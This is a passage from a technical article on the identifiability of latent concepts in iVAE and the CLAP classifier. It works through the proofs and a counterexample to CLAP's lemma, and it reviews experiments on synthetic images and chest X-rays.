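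The statistics of the two models are therefore linearly related, but $A$ can still mix heart and lung. Two further theorems reduce the mixing to a permutation. The first, for $k \ge 2$, assumes that the statistics are twice differentiable and that $f$ has all its second-order cross derivatives. The second, for $k = 1$, assumes that no statistic is monotonic (always rising or always falling) and that the partial derivatives of $f$ are continuous. Each learned latent is then an invertible function of exactly one true latent.

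### From equal images to matching concepts

The proof first removes the noise. Adding independent noise convolves the distribution of noise-free images with the noise density, and a Fourier transform turns this convolution into a product. Both models contain the same noise factor, so it cancels wherever it is nonzero. The noise-free distributions must then agree for every $u$.

The next step takes logarithms. For a given image, the log-density in the first model is

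$$\log \mathrm{vol}\,J_{f^{-1}}(x) + \sum_i \log Q_i(z_i) - \sum_i \log Z_i(u) + T(z)\cdot\lambda(u), \qquad z = f^{-1}(x),$$

where the first term measures how much $f^{-1}$ stretches or shrinks volume near $x$. Subtract the same expression at $u_0$ from the one at $u_l$. The volume term and the $Q_i$ drop out because neither depends on $u$. This is why the decoder's shape can be so general. What remains is linear in $T(z)$, and the second model gives a matching expression. With $nk$ such differences, the result is

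$$L^\top T(z) = \tilde L^\top \tilde T(\tilde z) + b,$$

where $b$ collects the normalizing constants. Since $L$ is invertible, multiplying by the inverse of $L^\top$ gives the relation in the theorem, with $A = L^{-\top}\tilde L^\top$. The third condition ensures that the statistics vary in enough directions for $A$ to be invertible too.

For two Gaussian latents with varying means and variances, the last step is short. Because $A$ is invertible, the learned heart variable $\tilde h$ and its square $\tilde h^2$ are each a linear combination of $h$, $h^2$, $l$ and $l^2$, plus a constant. None of these terms contains both $h$ and $l$, so the mixed second derivatives of $\tilde h$ and $\tilde h^2$ are zero. By the chain rule,

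$$\frac{\partial^2 \tilde h^2}{\partial h\,\partial l} = 2\,\frac{\partial \tilde h}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial \tilde h}{\partial l} + 2\,\tilde h\,\frac{\partial^2 \tilde h}{\partial h\,\partial l}.$$

The last term vanishes, so the product of the two first derivatives must also vanish, and $\tilde h$ can depend on only one of $h$ and $l$. A mixture such as $\tilde h = h + l$ fails because its square contains $2hl$. If $\tilde h$ depends on $h$, it has the form $ah + bh^2 + c$. Its square cannot contain $h^4$, so $b$ is zero. With Gaussian priors in both models, the concepts are thus identifiable up to permutation, scaling and a shift, which is a stronger result than the general theorem gives.

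If only the variances change, the relation becomes

$$h^2 = a\,\tilde h^2 + b\,\tilde l^2 + c,$$

and the argument is geometric. Neither $a$ nor $b$ can be negative, because $\tilde h$ and $\tilde l$ take all real values and $h^2$ is never below zero. Patients with $h = 0$ lie on a curve in the plane of $\tilde h$ and $\tilde l$. If $a$ and $b$ were both positive, the right-hand side would reach its minimum at a single point, so one of them has to be zero.

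### Groups that differ only in their means

If only the means change, the statistic is $z$ itself, with no squared term to reveal the mixing. Suppose three groups of patients have mean heart and lung values of $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, with variance 1 throughout. The 45-degree rotation from the previous section turns these means into $(0,0)$, $(1.41, 1.41)$ and $(-1.41, 1.41)$ and leaves the latents in every group independent with variance 1. A rival model with the rotated means and a decoder that undoes the rotation therefore produces the same images for every $u$. Adding groups does not help, because their means can be rotated too. Khemakhem and colleagues state this exception as a proposition. The basic theorem still holds, so the data rule out nonlinear mixing, but a doctor could not rely on a single variable to represent only the heart or only the lungs.

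The exception matters in practice because this prior is convenient. Lopez, Tagasovska and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling*, studied gene activity in cells after researchers had switched off a gene or added a drug. In their work, $u$ is the intervention, and the prior in their description of iVAE has a different mean for each intervention but unit variance for all. They also assume that each intervention shifts only a few latents. In the example above, this assumption favours the true model over the rotated one, because each of the last two groups differs from the first in one variable in the true model and in both variables in the rotated model. For recovery up to permutation, they cite a theorem by Lachapelle and colleagues that relies on this sparsity.

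### How many label values are enough

The required number of values of $u$ depends on what varies.

| What $u$ changes in each Gaussian latent | Statistics | Values for 2 latents | Values for 10 latents | What remains ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean only | $z$ | 3 | 11 | Any linear mixing that keeps the latents independent with unit variance |
| Variance only, mean zero | $z^2$ | 3 | 11 | Order, unit and sign |
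| Mean and variance | $z,\ z^2$ | 5 | 21 | Order, unit, sign and zero point |

The second row needs fewer values than the third because the modeller has assumed that the means do not vary. For two latents whose means and variances both vary, the following five groups suffice.

| Group | Heart: mean, variance | Lung: mean, variance | $\lambda(u_l) - \lambda(u_0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | |
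| 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ |
| 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 | $(0, \tfrac14, 0, 0)$ |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ |
| 4 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 | $(0, 0, 0, \tfrac14)$ |

The four differences form a matrix with determinant $1/16$, so $L$ is invertible. If group 4 instead consisted of patients whose heart and lung means are both 1, its difference from group 0 would be $(1, 0, 1, 0)$, the sum of the differences for groups 1 and 3. The determinant would then be zero, and the theorem would no longer apply, even with five groups. Khemakhem and colleagues point out that weights drawn independently at random satisfy the condition almost surely, but real disease groups do not differ at random.

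The number of values used for the conditioning variable also grows in proportion to the number of latents outside exponential families. *Nonparametric Factor Analysis and Beyond* (2025) uses $2n + 1$ values for $n$ latents. These counts are sufficient, and stronger assumptions about the decoder can reduce them. *Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) combines Gaussian groups with a piecewise-affine decoder and replaces the condition on $L$ with a weaker one: no affine map except the identity may carry the mixture of groups onto itself. With labels, $n + 1$ groups satisfy this condition if their means do not all lie in a common lower-dimensional plane, so three groups suffice for two latents instead of five. Without labels, two groups suffice unless their parameters take special values.

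Wu's requirement, together with some conditions on the decoder's pieces, determines the decoder up to a single affine change of the latents. The linear relation comes from the decoder's shape, whereas iVAE derives it from differences between labels. Wu uses independence within groups only after this, with further conditions on the variances, to reduce the affine change to a permutation and scaling. On this account, iVAE's factorized prior determines the final form of the guarantee but is not what makes the model identifiable. Wu's result does not yet cover X-rays because it assumes as many latents as measurements. Wu also mentions a result by Yang and colleagues that needs only two classes if the decoder preserves volume, though the data must include each example's class.

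### Experiments with known latents

In their main simulation, Khemakhem and colleagues generated 40 segments of 1,000 data points each and used the segment number as $u$. Each data point had five latents and five measurements. Within a segment, each latent was Gaussian with mean zero and its own variance between 0.5 and 3. They mixed the latents with a four-layer network and added noise with variance 0.01.

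The iVAE reached an MCC above 0.95. The comparison models were an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE, none of which has a conditional prior. The paper describes all three as failing to recover the latents, but it plots their scores without stating them in the text. In tests with two to five latents, the iVAE's advantage was largest at the higher numbers. The segment number alone cannot explain the iVAE's score. Every segment had mean zero, so the segment number carried no information about whether a latent was high or low.

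The conditions were favourable. The simulation had 40 segments, where six would have satisfied the count for five latents with one statistic each, and the model used the true noise variance. However, the networks used leaky ReLU units, whose slopes jump at zero, so the learned decoders did not meet the smoothness condition of the theorem for $k = 1$.

An ordinary VAE is also a weak baseline because it doesn't use $u$. Time-contrastive learning is a more informative comparison. This earlier method trains a network to predict the segment from the data and takes the latents from its last hidden layer. On the same kind of data, with 10 to 50 segments, iVAE did slightly better. Another experiment used a two-dimensional dataset in which one measurement was enough to predict the segment, because its mean changed strongly between segments. The contrastive network classified well without separating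 the latents, while iVAE still recovered them. A classifier only has to learn as much about the latents as the labels require, but an iVAE must also account for the rest of the data.

In these simulations, a higher ELBO went with better recovery across different network sizes and learning rates. Locatello and colleagues had found no consistent relationship between the two for models trained without labels. If the result carried over to real images, a hospital could use the ELBO to choose among trained models without knowing the true concepts. However, the simulated data came from the same family as the model, and real X-rays may not.

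For its test on real data, the paper compared iVAE with time-contrastive learning on brain scans of one man on 84 successive days. The day served as $u$, and each day had 518 measurements from six regions in and around the hippocampus. The paper used the latents recovered by each method to infer which regions influence which. Both methods produced some connections that contradict the known anatomy. Indirect effects could explain the wrong connections from iVAE, but not those from time-contrastive learning. This is encouraging but indirect evidence, because nobody knows the true latents.

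### When the label is a consequence of the concepts

The latents are plausibly independent given $u$ if $u$ is an external variable that affects them. *Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows* (2025) gives the standard reason for conditioning, which is that two signals that both depend on $u$ are correlated overall but can be independent once $u$ is known. If age affects both heart and lung shape, including age in $u$ removes that source of correlation, but including only a diagnosis does not.

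Conditioning on a diagnosis can also make concepts dependent. Suppose that heart and lung are each abnormal in 10% of patients, independently, and that a patient has the disease if at least one is abnormal. About 53% of diseased patients have an abnormal heart, but the share is 100% among those with normal lungs and 10% among those with abnormal lungs. The concepts are therefore strongly dependent given the label, even though they are independent in the whole population. Concept-based predictors often use labels of this type, since the concepts are supposed to explain the label.

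Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore allow dependence within groups. Their prior has at least two statistics for each latent, plus the outputs of a ReLU network that takes all latents as input. The number of values of $u$ must be one more than the total number of statistics, including the network outputs. Two Gaussian latents with one network output would need six values of $u$. The prior's normalizing constant has no formula, so they train the prior by score matching, which compares gradients of log-densities and does not need the constant.

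They prove recovery up to permutation and a possibly nonlinear change of each latent separately, but the result depends on the network being piecewise linear. If the extra statistic could be the product $hl$, each group could be a Gaussian with any correlation. Every invertible linear mixing of heart and lung would then give another model of the same kind that generates the same images. A ReLU network can approximate the product arbitrarily closely, so it would be hard to tell the true concepts from a mixture using data from correlated Gaussian groups.

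Lu and colleagues also tested how a conditional prior affects prediction. In their simulation, one latent causes the outcome and the other is a noisy effect of the outcome, with a noise level of 0.2 or 2 in training and 100 in the test. The full method and a version with an ordinary VAE had similar training errors, 0.29 and 0.26. On the test data, the mean squared error was 28 for the full method and 1,175 for the ordinary VAE version. Because only one latent was a cause, they left out the ReLU statistics, so the experiment supports conditioning on $u$ but does not test the weaker independence assumption.

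### Other assumptions in use

The theorem compares models with the same number of latents, but users rarely know that number. Khemakhem and colleagues simulated 80 measurements from 15 latents and trained models with 2 to 40 latents. The ELBO rose steeply until about 15 latents, so users might choose the number at which the curve bends. Real data may not show a clear bend, and Lopez and colleagues fix the number in advance.

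$u$ provides less variation than a count of labels suggests. A yes-or-no diagnosis has two values, enough for one latent with one varying statistic. Combining it with sex and five age bands gives 20 values, one fewer than the 21 needed for ten Gaussian concepts. If each of the three factors changes the weights $\lambda$ by its own fixed amount, regardless of the other two, these 20 groups supply only six independent differences. *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning* (2025) describes sufficient changes as hard to find in real-world data, and combines them with the assumption that each latent affects only some measurements, which allows both requirements to be weaker.

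Groups that differ only slightly can satisfy a theorem's conditions and still be of little use. In a one-dimensional example without labels, Wu calculated how much data a test needs to tell the true decoder from a rival. The required sample size rose from 29 to 29,211 as the margin by which the symmetry condition held fell from 0.64 to 0.02.

The theorem does not cover discrete data. Its second condition fails because many continuous latent states map to the same discrete value, so the mapping cannot be injective. Khemakhem and colleagues claimed in the published paper that the result extended to discrete data, but they later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim in a corrigendum. iVAE still did better than an ordinary VAE in their simulations with 100 discrete measurements and 10 latents, and they suspect that a different proof is possible. The gene-activity data of Lopez and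 colleagues consist of counts, so the guarantee does not formally apply to them.

A fourth theorem shows that, with unlimited data, iVAE learns the true parameters up to the ambiguity in the basic theorem, provided the encoder can represent the exact posterior and training finds the maximum of the ELBO. The usual encoder describes each image by independent Gaussians, but the exact posterior under a nonlinear decoder seldom has that form. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) adds that the theorem doesn't establish how many samples are needed.

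Because the encoder receives $u$, it can also return the group's prior without using the image. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Kim and colleagues which found that iVAEs disregard the observations in some cases. But Clapham et al. cite a proof by Wang and Cunningham that an identifiable latent space cannot collapse in this way. The finding and the proof are compatible if the proof applies to the model's exact posterior and the failures come from the trained encoder.

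Even a well-trained encoder is hard to use for diagnosis because it needs $u$ as an input, and for a new patient $u$ is the disease label the hospital wants to predict. A classifier built on this theory, such as CLAP, therefore has to infer the concepts from the image alone.

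## A classifier that discovers concepts from class labels

Taeb and colleagues presented CLAP, short for Concept Learning and Prediction, at a workshop of the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning. Like an iVAE, it learns from images and disease labels, but it can diagnose a new patient from the image alone. Its two encoders share a decoder, and only one of them receives the label. Taeb and colleagues claim that two label values can be enough to identify any number of concepts, far fewer than iVAE needs. The proof relies on a step that fails for general decoders but can be repaired for ReLU decoders.

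### The assumed process

In CLAP's model, the disease changes core factors such as heart and lung shape, and these combine with the style factors to produce the image:

$$z_c \mid y \sim N(\mu_y, D_y), \qquad z_s \sim N(\mu, G), \qquad x = f^*(z_c, z_s) + \varepsilon.$$

Each $D_y$ is diagonal, so the core factors are independent among patients with the same label. $G$ can be any covariance matrix, so style factors, such as a patient's build and the scanner's properties, may depend on each other. They do not depend on the disease or the core factors.

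Conditioning on a label can make concepts dependent if the concepts cause the label. CLAP avoids this problem by assuming that the label causes the concepts. Taeb and colleagues argue that heart and lung shape are typically direct consequences of a disease and often vary independently across patients who have it.

In the model, a factor is core if it is statistically linked to the label, whether or not it is medically relevant. If a hospital uses a portable scanner mainly for very sick patients, the scanner's effect on the image depends on the disease, so it counts as a core factor. CLAP might then show the doctor a "concept" that tracks the scanner, which would at least reveal the problem.

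### Why a predictive VAE can mix concepts

The obvious way to combine a VAE with a classifier is to add a classification term to the ELBO:

$$\mathcal L_p = \mathbb{E}_{q_p(z \mid x)}\big[\log p_f(x \mid z) + \log p_\psi(y \mid z_c)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_p(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The encoder $q_p$ receives only the image, and the classifier $p_\psi$ receives only the core factors. Taeb and colleagues prove that maximizing $\mathcal L_p$ gives the best predictions possible from the image, assuming unlimited data, no noise, the right number of latents and a suitable classifier.

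The learned core factors may still be mixtures such as $h + l$ and $h - l$. A linear classifier can compensate for any invertible linear mixing by adjusting its weights, and the decoder can undo the mixing before producing the image, so neither the classification term nor the reconstruction term changes.

The KL term offers some protection against mixing the concepts. In $\mathcal L_p$, the prior $p(z)$ is a Gaussian mixture with one component per label value, and the core factors are independent within each component. Most mixings would violate this independence. Kivva and colleagues' theorem implies that such a prior can determine the concepts even without labels if the decoder is piecewise affine. But $p(z)$ does not use the patient's label, so the model has to learn the clusters without it. Taeb and colleagues trained a model using only $\mathcal L_p$ on MPI3D, a dataset of artificial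 images of simple objects. The model predicted the labels well, but several true factors changed together in a single latent traversal.

### Two encoders and one decoder

CLAP adds a second objective, whose encoder also receives the label:

$$\mathcal L_{cl} = \mathbb{E}_{q_{cl}(z \mid x,y)}\big[\log p_f(x \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_{cl}(z \mid x,y)\,\|\,p(z_c \mid y)\,p(z_s)\big).$$

This is the iVAE objective with the disease label as the auxiliary variable, plus style factors with a standard Gaussian prior. This objective is meant to determine the concepts, while $\mathcal L_p$ trains an encoder that works without the label.

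Both encoders share the decoder $f$. If $f$ is one-to-one and there is no noise, each image $x$ has only one possible latent state, $f^{-1}(x)$. Both encoders then have to return that state, and the label adds no information about it.

When the measurements are noisy, the two encoders have different targets. Suppose healthy and diseased patients are equally common, and a single latent has variance 1 within each group, with mean 0 in healthy patients and 2 in diseased ones. The measurement is the latent plus noise of variance 1. For a measurement of 1, the best estimate of the latent is 0.5 in a healthy patient, 1.5 in a diseased one, and 1 if the diagnosis is unknown. Taeb and colleagues extend their analysis of $\mathcal L_{cl}$ to noisy images, but their theorem about the complete method assumes no noise.

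The full objective is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CLAP}} = \mathcal L_p + \mathcal L_{cl} - \lambda\,\rho(f, \psi).$$

The penalty $\rho$ deals with the unknown number of concepts. The designer provides more latents than necessary (10 core and 20 style latents in all the experiments), and the penalty pushes training to switch off the surplus. The decoder begins with a matrix $B$ and the classifier with a matrix $C$, and column $i$ of each contains the weights on latent $i$. In the theory, $\rho$ counts the core latents for which either column is nonzero, plus the style latents for which the column of $B$ is nonzero. A count has no useful gradient, so training replaces it with a sum over the core latents:

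$$\sum_{i} \big\|(B_i,\, C_i)\big\|_2.$$

Suppose the decoder needs weights of size 3 for a concept and the classifier needs weights of size 4. The penalty is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ if they share one latent, but 7 if they use two separate latents. When Taeb and colleagues removed the penalty on MPI3D, the model used some latents to reconstruct the image and others to predict the label. With such a split, an expert would see clear traversals for latents that have no influence on the diagnosis.

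For a new patient, CLAP uses only the encoder $q_p$. The mean of the encoder's output gives the concept values, and a linear classifier turns them into a separate score for each disease. The expert names the concepts by viewing traversals from the shared decoder.

### What the theorems claim

Assumption 1 requires the true and learned decoders to be continuous and one-to-one. It also requires two label values between which the variance of every core factor changes, each by a different ratio. For example, the variances of heart and lung could both be 1 in healthy patients but $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac12$ in diseased ones, so the ratios differ from each other and from 1. Taeb and colleagues add that different pairs of label values may separate different pairs of core factors.

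Assumption 2 requires the best possible classifier of $y$ from $z_c$ to belong to the class of simple classifiers that CLAP uses.

Under Assumption 1, with unlimited data, no noise and the correct number of latents, maximizing $\mathcal L_{cl}$ recovers the core factors up to permutation and scaling (Lemma 1). Theorem 1 covers the complete method and allows surplus latents. Under both assumptions, the two encoders give identical outputs, and the learned core factors predict the label as well as the whole image does and match the true factors up to permutation and scaling.

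The zero point of each concept is also undetermined, because the group means $\mu_y$ are free parameters. This affects the explanation for a single patient. If the weight on heart shape is 2 and the value is 1.4, heart shape contributes 2.8 to the score. An equally good model with its zero point one unit higher would give a value of 0.4 and a contribution of 0.8, and the classifier's constant term would be 2 higher, leaving the score unchanged. Comparing the patient with the average patient removes this ambiguity.

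The two assumptions conflict if the classifier is linear and the label is yes or no. Let concept $i$ have variance $v_{i0}$ in one group and $v_{i1}$ in the other. In the log-odds between the groups, the coefficient of $z_i^2$ is

$$\frac12\left(\frac{1}{v_{i0}} - \frac{1}{v_{i1}}\right),$$

which is zero only if the variances are equal, and Assumption 1 requires them to differ. A linear classifier therefore cannot give the exact probabilities. Adding a squared term for each concept would solve the problem and keep the model readable, since the score would still be a sum of one contribution per concept. Taeb and colleagues report that a linear classifier performed well on all their datasets, but Theorem 1 does not cover it in this case.

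### From a linear map to a permutation

The proof of Lemma 1 first shows that a model maximizes $\mathcal L_{cl}$ exactly when it reproduces the distribution of images for every label. The learned decoder of any such model has the form $f^* \circ g$, where $g$ is continuous and one-to-one. For every label, $g^{-1}(z)$ must be Gaussian with independent core factors.

Next, the proof states that continuous one-to-one maps which preserve Gaussianity are linear, and it replaces $g$ with a matrix $M$. Let $\Sigma^*_y$ be the true covariance of all the latents for label $y$, and $\Sigma_y$ the learned one. Then

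$$\Sigma^*_y = M\,\Sigma_y\,M^\top \quad \text{for every } y.$$

$M$ is the same for all labels, so comparing two labels constrains it. Let $a^*_i$ be the factor by which the variance of true latent $i$ changes between them, and $a_j$ the factor for learned latent $j$. Style factors have the value 1. Taeb and colleagues derive the constraint for an orthogonal matrix related to $M$ and use the uniqueness of eigendecompositions. For the entries of $M$ itself, with independent style factors for simplicity, it becomes

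$$a^*_i\,M_{ij} = M_{ij}\,a_j.$$

An entry $M_{ij}$ can therefore be nonzero only if $a^*_i = a_j$. The core values $a^*_i$ all differ from each other and from 1, so a learned latent cannot combine two core factors or a core factor with a style factor. Since $M$ is invertible, its core part is a permutation with scaling.

Unequal variance ratios thus rule out rotations for the same reason as in the clustered model of Kivva and colleagues.

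In Theorem 1, the maximum of $\mathcal L_p + \mathcal L_{cl}$ cannot exceed the sum of the two terms' separate maxima. The true decoder reaches both maxima, so every solution of the joint problem must too. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks as the data grow, and in the limit the penalty only selects the solution with the fewest latents. In the experiments, however, Taeb and colleagues multiplied the prediction term by a factor between 10 and 200, so they did not train on the unweighted sum analysed in the theorem.

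### The linear step

The radius-dependent rotation described earlier is continuous, one-to-one and nonlinear, yet it turns a standard Gaussian into another standard Gaussian. Published proofs that a normality-preserving map must be linear or affine need stronger conditions. *Only linear transformations preserve normality* (Ghosh, 1969) proves linearity only "under some conditions", and *Certain Characterizations of Normal Distribution via Transformations* (Hamedani and Volkmer, 2001) presents nonlinear maps that preserve normality. *Transformations preserving normality and Wishart-ness* (Nabeya and Kariya, 1986) proves that a one-to-one map must be affine if it preserves normality for two different means and every possible covariance matrix, whereas CLAP has only one covariance matrix per label value.

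A second label might still rule out all the nonlinear maps. The following derivation shows that it does not. Let there be two concepts, $h$ and $l$, and no style factors. Their densities are

$$p_1 = N(0, I), \qquad p_2 = N\big(0,\ \mathrm{diag}(\tfrac14, \tfrac12)\big),$$

which satisfy the variance condition in Assumption 1. With $c = 3h^2 + l^2$, dividing one density by the other gives $p_2 = 2\sqrt2\; e^{-c/2}\, p_1$.

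Now let every point $(h, l)$ move with a velocity $v$ that depends on its position. The movement leaves a density $p$ unchanged if the divergence of $pv$ is zero, because as much probability then flows into each small region as flows out. Choose

$$v = \frac{1}{p_1}\,J\,\nabla\phi(c) = \frac{\phi'(c)}{p_1}\,(-2l,\ 6h),$$

where $J$ turns a vector by 90 degrees and $\phi'$ is a smooth function that is positive for $c$ between 1 and 2 and zero elsewhere.

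1. The flow preserves $p_1$. The vector $p_1 v$ equals $(-\partial\phi/\partial l,\ \partial\phi/\partial h)$, and its divergence is the difference between two equal mixed derivatives.
2. The flow preserves $p_2$. By the product rule,

$$\mathrm{div}(p_2 v) = 2\sqrt2\; e^{-c/2}\Big[\mathrm{div}(p_1 v) - \tfrac12\,\nabla c \cdot (p_1 v)\Big].$$

The first term in the bracket is zero by step 1. The second is zero because $\nabla c = (6h, 2l)$ is perpendicular to $(-2l, 6h)$.

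3. The flow gives a continuous one-to-one map. The velocity is smooth and vanishes outside a bounded elliptical ring, so no point can escape to infinity. Following the flow for one unit of time defines a smooth map $T$ with a smooth inverse.
4. $T$ is not linear. It leaves every point with $c \le 1$ in place. A linear map that does this must be the identity, but $T$ moves the points in the ring.

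A rival model with concepts $T(z)$ and decoder $f^* \circ T^{-1}$ therefore produces the same images as the true model for both labels. Its concepts are also independent Gaussians with the same variances, so Lemma 1 is false as stated.

To see the effect on individual patients, set the height of $\phi'$ so that the point $(0.71,\ 0)$ makes a quarter turn around its ellipse and arrives at $(0,\ 1.22)$. Both densities are 0.61 times as high at the new position, and the map compensates by stretching area there by a factor of 1.65. For three patients with average lungs, the two models give these values:

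| True heart, lung | $c$ | Learned heart, lung |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0 | 0.75 | 0.50, 0 |
| 0.71, 0 | 1.50 | 0, 1.22 |
| 0.90, 0 | 2.43 | 0.90, 0 |

The ring contains about 18% of healthy patients and 24% of diseased ones, and a wider range for $\phi'$ would include more.

Theorem 1 also fails. The log-odds between the two groups depend only on $c$, which $T$ leaves unchanged, so each patient's prediction stays the same when the same classifier uses the wrong concepts. The model with the wrong concepts has the same number of latents and the same minimal penalty.

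In the example, both variances fall. If one rose and the other fell, the curves of constant $c$ would be hyperbolas instead of ellipses, and points on them could escape to infinity. A third latent, whether a concept or a style factor, removes this restriction. Let $c$ be the logarithm of the ratio between any two Gaussian densities that satisfy the model, and let $\eta$ be a smooth function that is zero outside a small ball. The velocity

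$$v = \frac{1}{p_1}\,\nabla c \times \nabla\eta$$

preserves both densities for the same two reasons as before: $p_1 v$ has zero divergence, and $v$ is perpendicular to $\nabla c$. With three or more latents and a general decoder, two label values are therefore never enough, whatever their means and variances.

There appears to be no published correction of the CLAP proof. The closest result is in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran et al., 2023), which studies interventions on latent variables rather than class labels. An appendix uses the same strategy of building a nonlinear flow that preserves two Gaussians.

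### Repair by more label values

Each additional label value adds another density ratio that must match. If the example included a third group with variances $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac14$, the flow would also have to keep $h^2 + 3l^2$ constant. Together with $3h^2 + l^2$, this fixes $h^2$ and $l^2$ separately, so the flow could not move anyone.

The general argument is the one for iVAE, adjusted for style factors. The iVAE theorem requires every latent to depend on the auxiliary variable, and style factors do not. Subtracting the log-densities for two labels cancels the style terms, so the argument can be restricted to the core factors. With $k$ core factors and $2k+1$ sufficiently different label values, the reasoning about squares from the previous section then shows that each core factor depends linearly on one learned variable.

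This restores the guarantee for the core factors but removes the advantage Taeb and colleagues claim over iVAE, because ten concepts again need 21 label values instead of two.

Traversals can mislead even with many labels. Suppose the style factors are brightness and contrast, both standard Gaussian, and a rival model rotates this pair by an angle that depends on heart shape. For any given heart shape, the rotated pair is still standard Gaussian, so the rival fits equally well for every label. Its heart value is correct, but if an expert changes that value and holds the learned style factors fixed, the brightness and contrast of the decoded image change too. The expert may wrongly conclude that the heart variable mixes heart shape with style.

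Fewer labels are enough if their effects are simpler. Buchholz and colleagues assume that each intervention directly changes one latent and that at least one intervention targets each latent. Then $d$ interventions and a baseline determine the $d$ latents up to a linear map, for any differentiable one-to-one decoder that meets a mild regularity condition. If each intervention also removes its target's dependence on its causes, the latents are determined up to permutation and scaling. In a hospital, this would require a healthy group and, for each latent, a disease that directly affects only that latent. CLAP's style factors violate this requirement by definition, because no disease changes them.

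Adding environments can help even when the decoder is linear. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (2022) gives an example with two Gaussian latents in which two environments are too few and three are enough.

### Repair by a piecewise-affine decoder

The other fix keeps the two labels and restricts the decoder. If the true and learned decoders are both continuous, one-to-one ReLU networks, the map $g$ between their latents is piecewise affine. For each label, $g$ maps part of one Gaussian density to part of another within a single piece. Two Gaussian densities that agree on a small region agree everywhere, so the affine map from that piece maps the whole first Gaussian to the second.

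The affine maps on any two neighbouring pieces carry the same Gaussian to the same Gaussian and agree on the boundary between the pieces, so they are either identical or differ by a reflection across that boundary. A reflection would fold the space onto itself, and $g$ would no longer be one-to-one. All the pieces therefore share one affine map, and the last part of CLAP's proof gives recovery up to permutation, scaling and a shift.

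This argument adapts the approach of Kivva and colleagues to data with labels. They also show why their condition requires both a Gaussian-mixture latent distribution and a piecewise-affine decoder. If the decoder is arbitrary, any two Gaussian mixtures can generate the same data, and if the latent distribution is arbitrary, two piecewise-affine decoders can generate the same data without being related by an affine map.

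The repair is relevant to CLAP in practice because Taeb and colleagues built its decoder from ReLU units. It doesn't help if the process that produces X-rays is curved, because a large ReLU network can closely approximate both the true decoder and the rival decoder $f^* \circ T^{-1}$.

### Tests on images with known factors

Taeb and colleagues tested CLAP on three datasets of objects whose true factors are known. They chose two or three factors as the concepts and computed yes-or-no labels from them. On MPI3D, for instance, one label is "yes" for large objects that are green, red or blue. Their labelling rules produce the following numbers of label combinations, compared with the $2k+1$ values that the repaired theorem requires for a general decoder.

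| Dataset | Concepts | Labels | Combinations that occur | Values needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | Shape, size, colour | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| Shapes3D | Object colour, size | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| SmallNORB | Object type, lighting | 3 | 4 | 5 |

CLAP's accuracy was above 0.99 on all three datasets. In the traversals, each chosen concept appeared as a separate latent, and the classifier gave the remaining latents negligible weight.

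The data do not follow CLAP's model, however. The factors are discrete rather than Gaussian, and the labels are consequences of the concepts rather than causes, which makes the concepts dependent in some groups. Among MPI3D cubes and spheres for which all four labels are "no", every small object is red or blue, and every large one is white, brown or olive. On SmallNORB, the labels divide the six lighting conditions into 0–2 and 3–5. If all conditions are equally common, lighting therefore has the same variance in every group, contrary to Assumption 1. CLAP's success on these data may come from tolerance to violations of its assumptions, from the architecture or from the choice of settings, and the experiments do not distinguish these explanations.

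The evidence for recovery is also mostly visual. The researchers report traversals rather than an MCC, which they could have computed because the true factors are available. They also chose the settings by viewing traversals on the training images, and they defend this as realistic because an expert would select a model the same way in practice. But on synthetic data, the person choosing knows the correct concepts and can prefer a setting that shows them, which a hospital looking for unknown concepts could not do.

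In another test, the researchers trained CLAP on MPI3D with only the first label, and concept recovery became worse. This agrees with the counterexample, since one yes-or-no label gives two label values. But the result does not show that the number of label values was the cause, because a single label may also fail to change the variances of shape, size and colour as Assumption 1 requires.

Taeb and colleagues compared CLAP with two earlier predictors. Self-Explaining Neural Networks (SENN), which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced in 2018, learn concepts with an autoencoder and combine them linearly, using weights that another network computes for each image. SENN illustrates a concept with prototypes, the training images that represent it best. In one example, the prototypes for a single concept differed in colour, shape and camera angle. This suggests that the concept does not represent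 colour or shape alone, but prototypes are harder to judge than traversals because even a perfect colour concept would have prototypes of many shapes, whereas a traversal changes one variable at a time.

The other predictor, CCVAE (Joy et al., 2021), is a VAE that uses the labels to shape its latent variables. It allows traversals, so the comparison with CLAP is more direct. Taeb and colleagues, again judging by eye, found that its learned variables did not match the true factors on Shapes3D.

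### Chest X-rays

For a medical test, Taeb and colleagues used the Chest X-ray dataset, in which each image has 14 yes-or-no disease labels. These allow up to 16,384 combinations, so a shortage of label values is unlikely to be the obstacle. Whether the disease groups differ in enough independent ways is unknown. The researchers left SENN out of this test because of its results on the synthetic images.

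CLAP reached an accuracy of 0.903 and CCVAE 0.898. The paper gives no error bars, so the difference could be due to chance. It also does not report how common the diseases are in the test images. If a disease occurs in 10% of images, a classifier that always predicts "no disease" is right 90% of the time. The results therefore suggest that CLAP's structure reduces accuracy little, if at all, compared with CCVAE, but they do not show that either model is good at diagnosis.

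The traversals differed more clearly. CLAP's showed changes in separate parts of the image, which the researchers named "heart shape" and "lung shape". In the CCVAE traversals they present, features of both changed together. CLAP's output is easier to use for a doctor who has to name the variables. But nobody knows the true concepts behind these images, and a variable that appears to change only the heart may still respond to something that is hard to see. The paper notes that the changes were subtle. Its acknowledgments list one person who helped interpret the X-rays, and it reports no test in which several doctors named the concepts independently.

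Taeb and colleagues also cite the weights as a sign that the concepts are meaningful. They consider it natural that lung shape had a higher weight for lung infiltration, a condition in which dense substances collect in the lungs, than for atelectasis. But atelectasis also affects the lungs, so the opposite order would have been just as easy to explain.

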